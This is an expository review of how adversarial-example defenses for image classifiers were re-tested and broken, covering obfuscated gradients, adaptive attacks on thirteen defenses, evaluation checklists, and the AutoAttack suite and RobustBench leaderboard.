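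Still, the best system Xie's group presented combined the randomization with an adversarially trained network instead of the plain Inception-v3 network. It kept at least 86% accuracy against every attack in the 21-pattern test. A version of it came second of 107 in a 2017 competition, scoring 0.924 compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. The organizers scored every defense on images from the same 156 attacks, so the competition tested defenses against static attacks. The 0% accuracy in Athalye's study is strong evidence that randomization alone does not stop a white-box attacker, but the study gives no result for the combined system.

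### Cleaning an image before classifying it

Two of the nine defenses use a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like, to remove an attacker's changes. Later purification defenses used the same idea with newer generative models. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, adjusts the pixels one by one to find a more probable image close to the input and classifies that image. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system, arguing that computing gradients through the cleaning step would take a lot of computation and that the gradients would vanish. BPDA avoids that computation by calculating gradients as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged, and it cut accuracy to 9%.

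Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. The defense searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose image is closest to the input, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of the input. When the designers computed gradients through this whole search, their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change to the input.

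Athalye and colleagues have a third technique for such loops, called reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the preprocessor leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The loop then drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of $h$ is the generator itself, and the attacker minimizes

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

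where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. The search stays among images that the generator can produce and looks for one that resembles $x$ but has a different label. It succeeded every time, with changes about 1.4 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist even among the generator's own images.

These images did not fool the actual defense, however. A perfect search would return each one unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is approximate and ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier often gets right. The study therefore demonstrated reparameterization only on an idealized version of a defense. Attacking the defense as implemented required a return to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy. This was the only partial break among the seven. The largest successful changes had a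 straight-line distance of about 4, roughly where people begin to notice changes on MNIST.

### The nine results

The table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.031 unless otherwise noted. The distances for input transformations and Defense-GAN use other measures.

| Defense | Data | Designers' result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
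| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0–1% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | designers' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | tested only with single gradient steps | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing, plain network | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% for the strongest version | 55%; 0% for an idealized version |
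| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% at a budget of 0.015 | claim held |

The two defenses whose claims held both used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues. The other was a variant by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, who had tested it with the logit attack and reported the low accuracy that resulted. Their claim was accurate, but their defense was much weaker than Mądry's, which keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

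The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality is a less obvious case, because Ma and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack on it. The detector uses the values in the network's inner layers to measure how far an image lies from its nearest neighbors, and adversarial images tend to score higher. The attack was designed to fool the classifier and lower this score at the same time, but it never worked. Athalye and colleagues explain that an image's nearest neighbors change as the image changes, so the direction toward the current neighbors is often wrong.

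The successful attack targeted only the classifier, using images built to be misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. An attack designed around the detector had failed, so tailoring an attack to a defense doesn't by itself make the attack strong.

### Disputes over what the designers had claimed

Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they had intended their detector only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Athalye's group reported this but tested the detector anyway, because other people might use it as a defense and Ma's paper had argued that it was hard to evade. Testing it seems fair as a warning to those people, but including it in the count makes "seven broken defenses" a slight overstatement.

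A more substantial dispute concerns *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which tested five ways of altering an image before classification. The simplest were cropping, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. A fourth keeps a random set of pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, taken from a database of a million.

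The main results from Guo's group are for what they call a gray-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know that a defense exists. Their best defense stopped 60% of strong attacks in this setting. Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge, and used EOT for the random steps and BPDA for the steps without a usable gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to almost zero at the smallest distortion Guo's group had considered.

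On a narrow reading, the new attack leaves the gray-box result intact, because the new attacker knows something that the old one did not. But it refutes a broader claim by Guo and colleagues, who wrote that a complex, random transformation without usable gradients makes attacks difficult even for someone who knows both the classifier and the transformation. They also faulted earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle.

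After the re-test, the designers told Athalye's group that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. Athalye's group reports this in a footnote but gives no result for such an attacker. A secret set of patches might qualify as the small, replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow, if an attacker could not work it out from queries, but someone would have to state that threat model and test it.

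In their talk slides, Athalye and colleagues also respond to the complaint that they broke the parts of some defenses separately but never the whole. They concede this, but reply that combining weak defenses usually helps little unless there is an argument that each covers the others' weaknesses, and they cite experiments by Warren He and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues had usually not tested combinations with adversarial training, although some of those they did test were worse than adversarial training alone. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the combinations, but weaker evidence than an attack on them would be.

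### An error in one of the attacks

The same slides include a warning that some of the attack results might be wrong, along with a pointer to the public code. One incorrect result concerned the defense in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon et al., 2018), which randomly sets some of a network's inner values to zero and scales up the rest. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the 2018 attack had targeted a weakened version of the defense.

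In a layer with $m$ inner values $h_j$, the defense draws $r$ times with replacement, choosing value $j$ with probability $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$. It keeps every value that comes up at least once, so the chance of keeping value $j$ is

$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^{r}.$$

The designers set $r$ equal to $m$, which drops about 37% of the values in a layer of 1,000 equal-sized values. The original defense makes up for the lost accuracy by averaging its output over many random passes. Carlini left out this averaging when he wrote the version for the 2018 study, so he needed $r = 2m$ to get accuracy on ordinary images back to about 83%. That setting drops only about 14% of the values in the same example, so the defense he attacked was much less random than the one Dhillon and colleagues had proposed.

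The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct version of the defense, which averages over 100 passes. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it reached its target class on fewer than half of the images. Adversarial images built on the network without the defense succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini took this as a sign of gradient masking and changed the attack, which then cut accuracy to 0.1%. The new version keeps the random dropping on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if nothing had been dropped, which is BPDA again.

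So the conclusion about this defense was right even though the published evidence for it was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini say that the need for a different value of $r$ should have revealed the mistake at the time, and that they found it only because both groups had released their code. They also warn that BPDA follows an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse unless the attacker applies it carefully. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

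### Five warning signs, and a defense that showed none of them

Athalye and colleagues also set out signs that a defense is masking its gradients. Each is a result that should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack has more chances to improve the image, so it has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning both showed this sign.
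3. An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class. The designers' own attacks on Defense-GAN and on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector fell short in this way.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. They suggest trying at least 100,000 random changes per image.
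5. A larger distortion budget doesn't raise the success rate, although it permits every change that the smaller budget did.

Xie's results on random resizing look like an example of the first sign, since accuracy was 32.8% under the single-step attack and 62.9% under the iterative logit attack. But the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because the logit attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its images are only just misclassified, so a small resizing can undo the effect.

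Every masking defense that Athalye's group knew of showed at least one of the signs. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but some later researchers used it as a checklist and treated passing it as evidence that their defenses' robustness was real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that used the list this way and re-test the defense from one of them.

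That defense, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise to a network during training and use. In its default form, each weight $v$ becomes $v + \alpha\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh noise with about the same spread as the layer's weights, and training sets the scale $\alpha$. The designers combined this with adversarial training and reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD, restarted five times. They repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a newer type of image classifier. The table gives accuracy for the version that uses one noise scale per layer.

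| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

For ResNet-50 at the larger budget, the noise appeared to add about ten percentage points of robust accuracy but actually removed about six. The other tested versions of the defense showed the same reversal at both budgets. The noise did raise accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.1% to 82.0% for ResNet-50 at the larger budget, so it may have partly traded robustness for ordinary accuracy.

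The checklist probably missed this because most of its signs compare attacks with one another. Strong masking can make a weak attack beat a strong one, but mild noise makes the gradient attacks somewhat weaker and can leave their order unchanged. On the noisy ResNet-50 at 4/255, a single-step attack left 71.2% accuracy and PGD left 60.6%, which is the order expected when attacks work properly. With EOT, they left 60.6% and 44.5%. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but caution that some forms of masking may evade that too.

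## Thirteen defenses that their authors had tested adaptively, 2020

By early 2019, Carlini and colleagues had published detailed advice on how researchers could attack their own defenses, including a checklist of the testing mistakes they had seen most often. For each item, they knew of several failed evaluations where that check would have revealed the flaw. A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but the new attacks got past all thirteen defenses.

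### The 2019 checklist

The table groups the main items by purpose.

| Purpose | Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Say what the attacker wants, knows and may change | A claim that no experiment could refute, or that anyone could refute trivially |
| | Report accuracy on unaltered inputs, including how many a detector rejects | Robustness gained by failing on ordinary inputs |
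| Adapt the attack | Attack the complete defense, with a loss that suits it | An attack that fails because it ignores a component |
| | Average over randomness and approximate steps that have no gradient | Gradient masking |
| | Use attacks that work in different ways, including one that needs only the predicted label | Several similar attacks that all fail for the same reason |
| Check convergence | Double the number of steps and see whether success rises | An attack that stops too early |
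| | Try other step sizes and random starting points | A search that gets stuck |
| Run sanity tests | Raise the distortion budget until every attack succeeds | A faulty attack |
| | Switch off the randomness or the defense itself and attack again | A bug, or masking by a part that nobody meant as a defense |
| | Try any new attack on a model known to be weak | An attack that never works on anything |
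| Release code | Publish the code and the trained model | Mistakes that a written description hides |

Convergence is easy to neglect because extra steps take computing time. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million steps. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Releasing code also saves other researchers a lot of work. In the 2018 study of nine defenses, Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

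Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors included attackers who didn't know about the detector, solely to show that some detectors failed even against them. In the checklist, they regretted not making this purpose explicit and discouraged others from citing the study as a reason to test against such attackers.

Carlini and colleagues say the items on the list are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could satisfy them all, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses of the time, did not satisfy every item. They warn that following the list without thinking about the particular defense would probably do harm.

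### How the 2020 study chose and attacked the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues took the thirteen defenses from recent ICLR and ICML conferences and from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They looked for defenses that clearly illustrated an idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they picked only one. They reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that held up. But the sample wasn't random, so thirteen failures out of thirteen can't be used to estimate the failure rate for all defenses.

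By their count, the share of defenses with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. "Nearly all" somewhat overstates the share among these thirteen because, by their own descriptions, three of the papers contained no explicit adaptive analysis and at least one more relied on standard attacks.

For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, which was available for all thirteen, publicly or on request. They wrote down why the original test might have missed a weakness, then built an attack to check. To build it, they chose a loss and a method to optimize it, and revised both after each failure. They kept to the designers' threat models and used only techniques that other researchers had already published. The designers of twelve defenses replied and confirmed the results.

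Most figures below are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defense | Idea | Earlier test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detect images whose scores shift under noise | caught 71.4% of adaptive attacks | caught none |
| Generative classifier | Model how each class produces images | above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
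| Sparse Fourier transform | Compress the image first | over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | median attack changed 14.8 pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Train each class toward a fixed point | 24% under a standard attack | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to disagree | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
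| EMPIR | Let networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | Compare transcripts of part and whole | attacks with no distortion limit sometimes failed | every attack succeeded |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Drop random pixels and reconstruct them | 50% | 32% |
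| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | Train a robust detector for each class | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Check both stability under noise and ease of attack | two attacks succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time at 0.1 | 0%, with no attacks caught |

The attacks defeated some defenses without reducing their accuracy to zero. Mixup inference ended at 43.9%, but its adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without the defense, so nearly all the apparent gain had disappeared. ME-Net with adversarial training fell below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same type of network. Tramèr and colleagues did find some real robustness in the ordinary version of ME-Net, which had never been trained on attacks. They could not reduce its classifier's accuracy below 10%, even after removing the pixel-dropping step.

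### k-winners-take-all

A network usually passes each layer's values through a simple function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

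Suppose a layer has the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and $k$ is 2. The function passes on 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the function passes on 5.00, 0, 3.02 and 0 instead. The next layer may give those two positions very different weights, so the network's output can jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, small changes to the input will very probably alter which values the function passes on.

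They knew about the 2018 attacks on obfuscated gradients and argued that this defense was different because it made the gradient undefined instead of hiding it. BPDA would need a smooth substitute for the function in every layer, and they expected the errors to build up until the attack failed. They did not report testing this.

They tested the defense with four standard gradient attacks and with adversarial examples transferred from other networks. With ordinary training, the defended network kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. They also checked for one of the 2018 warning signs, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, and didn't find it. But their only black-box attacks were transfers, which Tramèr and colleagues say typically succeed less than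 half the time even at their best, so this was a weak check on a defense that was said to keep 50% accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, up from 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the scores along a random direction, changing the input by no more than 0.1%, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gives the slope of the current stretch but no information about the next jump.

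An attacker can get a more useful direction by averaging the loss over a small region, which smooths out the jumps. If $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient of that average can be estimated from $M/2$ pairs of points on opposite sides of the image:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

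Each pair shows which side has the higher loss, and the estimate shifts toward that side. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 noisy points at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defense therefore removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

There is some doubt about how they computed the direction. They describe estimating it from differences in the loss, as above, but the formula they print averages the network's gradients at the noisy points, which would leave out the jumps. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later re-test of several defenses, also describes their attack as white-box and says they did not try one that only queries the network. Either way, the defense fails under its own white-box threat model.

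### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on the idea that adversarial changes are fragile. An attack fits its changes closely to one image, so random noise should partly undo them and move the classifier's scores back toward the true class. The same noise should affect a natural image's scores much less.

Let $y$ be the class the network predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector measures how much of the predicted class's lead disappears, on average, when it adds noise $\delta$:

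$$D_i(x) = \big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $z$ stands for the logits. It flags the image if the loss of lead exceeds a threshold for any class. For example, noise might reduce a natural image's lead from 8 to 7, while an adversarial image's lead falls from 30 to 15. The adversarial image still has the larger lead, but the drop of 15 gives it away.

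On CIFAR-10, the best version caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of natural images. Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defense. They took the method that Carlini and Wagner had used against Feinman's dropout detector and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector caught 71.4% of these attacks, with 4.5% false alarms. Their direct attack on the statistical test worked less well.

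They concluded that even an attacker aware of the defense could not evade it. Even their own figures did not support this claim, since more than a quarter of the attack images went undetected and almost all of those fooled the underlying classifier.

Their attack failed so often because PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, which gives that class an abnormally large lead. Averaging over noise makes the lead survive noise better, but the lead without noise can still grow even larger, and the detector measures the difference between the leads with and without noise. Carlini and Wagner's logit attack has the opposite problem, because its lead is so small that a little noise can eliminate it.

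Tramèr and colleagues instead made the adversarial image's scores look ordinary. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimized

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

If the two sets of logits match, the network gives the wrong label with normal confidence. The detector caught only 17% of these images, or 10% in a version that took more computation and used ten kinds of noise. The attackers then averaged the logit-matching objective over the noise. The resulting images fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of them, though it did flag some natural images by mistake. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

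The original test sensibly averaged over noise but needed a different objective. The result applies to detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Matching another image's logits is much harder on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues left combining the detector with such a network as an open question.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. It would be more robust if each adversarial example fooled only one or two of them, but separately trained networks often make the same mistakes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the networks to agree on the right class but differ in their predictions for the other classes. Given a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "truck".

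The training loss for networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_{CE}(f_m(x),y)\;-\;\alpha\,H(f(x))\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, summed over the members. $H$ is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. The last term takes each member's probabilities without the top class, scales them to a vector of length 1, and measures the volume that these vectors span. The volume is larger when the vectors point in different directions, so training rewards disagreement among the members. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two rewards.

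This design does not block gradients, so standard attacks on the whole ensemble should work. Pang and colleagues ran many of them and reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01. But three of the main attacks were closely related to PGD, and each took ten steps of a tenth of the budget. A pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction, so an early step in the wrong direction could not be made up later.

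Two results might have raised suspicion. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, above the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network, and the main text did not discuss this surprising result. In addition, PGD often did worse than a version that differed only in starting from the original image instead of a random point nearby. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had not converged, and mostly just ran them for longer:

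| Attack at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48.4% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| The same, with 50 steps | 20% |
| The same, with 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 steps per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that works back from distant misclassified images | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Doubling the number of steps, as the checklist advises, would have exposed most of this problem. Pang and colleagues could not have followed this advice in the first version of their paper, which appeared a month before the checklist.

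### Errors that recurred

Several designers attacked something other than the defense they had built. The sparse Fourier defense compresses images before classifying them. Its designers made adversarial examples for a plain classifier and showed that compressing the images removed the effect. Every step of the compression had a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed without a defense. The designers' claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels was also implausible, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to alter which digit a person sees.

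Mixup inference blends each input with randomly chosen images. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the resulting perturbations, but if each attack has failed, the average will probably fail too. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient over random blends at every step, which made the gradient more reliable.

A subtler error is to optimize an objective that can rise without making the attack more successful. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, and even a perfect search can fail with one. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier first picks a label, and a detector for that label then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier had picked "dog", the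 attack might use its limited budget to raise the "truck" score, even though only the "dog" detector's score mattered. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one wrong class at a time, raised only the matching detector's score, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected the defense to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

Needlessly complex attacks can make these errors harder to find. The detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* checks that an image's prediction stays stable under noise and that only a few attack steps are needed to change it, as with natural images. The designers tried to beat both checks with a four-term loss, but two of the terms had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks.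 This attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

They also found that the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, which normally makes every step the same size. When a network is confident, the gradient can be smaller than $10^{-5}$, so without the sign function each step barely changes the image. This explained why attacks using one loss succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks using another succeeded 32% of the time, when the two normally differ by only a few percentage points. The designers said they had left out the sign function on purpose, but the detector used the same procedure to judge how easy an image was to attack.

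These errors are worth checking for, but an attack does not strictly have to avoid them. EMPIR classifies inputs by a vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked it with a loss that averaged the networks' probabilities, because this was simple. They knew the loss was inconsistent, since it could waste effort on changing the third network's prediction when two votes were enough, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

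### Why designers miss weaknesses in their own defenses

Every successful attack used known methods, so the designers did not lack tools. The study found that they often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it enough for their own. Roth and colleagues, for example, reused an attack that had been adapted to the earlier dropout detector.

The study gives less evidence about why this happened so often. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers were partly responsible because they presented only the attack that worked, without the failed attempts or the reasoning behind it, so their own paper describes each attack from the first reading onward. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on a defense readily believe in it, especially once the standard attacks fail. A failed attack looks much the same whether the defense is strong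 or the attack has a bug, and a designer who hopes the defense is strong may not look very hard for a bug. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

Designers may also have an incentive to stop testing early, because finding a successful attack could leave them with no paper to publish. This is conjecture, since neither study measured how long designers spent on their attacks or what they hoped to find. Nothing in the study suggests bad faith. The designers shared their code, and nearly all of them confirmed the new results.

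Selection could produce the same pattern even if every designer were careful. If designers abandon the defenses they break, the published defenses are the ones that survived their designers' attacks, either because the defense was strong or because the attack was weak. If strong defenses are rare, most published defenses will have survived because the attacks were weak. Testing by other researchers should help, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

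### Why they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated"

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defense. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. A fixed collection of attacks therefore can't establish that a new defense is robust, however well those attacks worked against earlier ones. They urge researchers not to use even their own thirteen attacks as templates.

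They also compared their results with those of AutoAttack, the leading automated set of attacks at the time. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that their attacks broke completely. It could not run directly on many of the others, including the detectors.

This is a strong argument against relying on any fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't rule out automation by a program that could read a new defense, work out why an attack had failed, and write a different attack. In 2020 that work needed a person, though researchers have since begun to give it to AI agents.

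## A standard attack suite and the defenses it misjudged

A fixed set of attacks can catch many weak defenses with little effort and lets readers compare results across papers, but it can't prove that a new defense is robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built such a set, called AutoAttack, and ran it on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. For 48 of the models, it found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. Many researchers have since used it as their main test, including on randomized defenses, where it has sometimes greatly overestimated their robustness.

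### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD needs someone to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defense look strong, as happened with the ensemble trained to disagree. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the distortion budget to explore the permitted region, then reduces it during the run to refine the best result. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it kept the same step size at the last check and has found no higher loss since. After each halving, it goes back to the best image so far.

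The two versions of Auto-PGD differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, whose gradient can round to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\ell_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{Z_{\text{wrong}} - Z_{\text{true}}}{Z_{\text{first}} - Z_{\text{third}}}.$$

The numerator is the best wrong class's logit minus the true class's, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the three highest logits are 8, 5 and 2, and the true class has the 8, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, so making a network's logits larger doesn't protect it from an attack that uses this loss. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has a higher logit than the true one. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, trying the nine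 highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time.

An attack's loss function can determine whether it succeeds. On a network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, one of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr's 2020 study, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% when it used cross-entropy and at 0% when it used the DLR loss.

The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, rather than the highest loss within a budget. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image without using gradients, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

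Croce and Hein fixed the settings of all four attacks for every model and dataset, so a designer can't choose settings, deliberately or by accident, that make the attacks fail. But if the attacks are poorly suited to an unusual defense, the evaluator can't adjust them without departing from the standard test.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Suppose attack A fools a network on images 1 to 50 of a 100-image test, and attack B fools it on images 51 to 100. Each attack gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does the average of the two. But a real attacker can try both on each image and use whichever works. This fools the network on all 100 images, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

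AutoAttack therefore counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It runs the attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves computation without changing the score. The table lists the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255. Bilateral adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training meant to be faster.

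| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
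| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

In these rows, combining the attacks lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points below the best single attack's result, because the stronger attacks mostly succeed on the same images. The larger benefit is that other attacks can compensate when one fails badly. FAB left the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, but Square Attack eliminated most of that accuracy.

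The results also changed which defenses looked best. By its designers' figures, bilateral adversarial training beat Mądry's network by more than 11 points, but under AutoAttack it was almost 15 points worse.

Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the 49 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the one model whose accuracy did not fall, the result differed from the original by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used a test that took much more computation, with 180 restarts. Some of the smaller gaps may be sampling error, since a few of the original tests used only part of the test set. Croce and Hein could include only models they could obtain or retrain, and several designers did not reply or could not supply theirs.

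Croce and Hein made a separate version for randomized defenses, now usually called AutoAttack-rand. It averages each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 random draws (Expectation over Transformation, or EOT). It leaves out FAB because FAB's images are only just misclassified, and a little randomness can reverse the misclassification. In all nine tests of randomized defenses, accuracy under this version was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Croce and Hein concluded that AutoAttack was also suitable for randomized defenses. That conclusion was too strong, because beating nine weak evaluations doesn't show that the attack comes close to the worst case.

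### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and Hein then helped build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses a perturbation budget of 8/255. The organizers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, and designers must publish a paper and share the trained network. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind.

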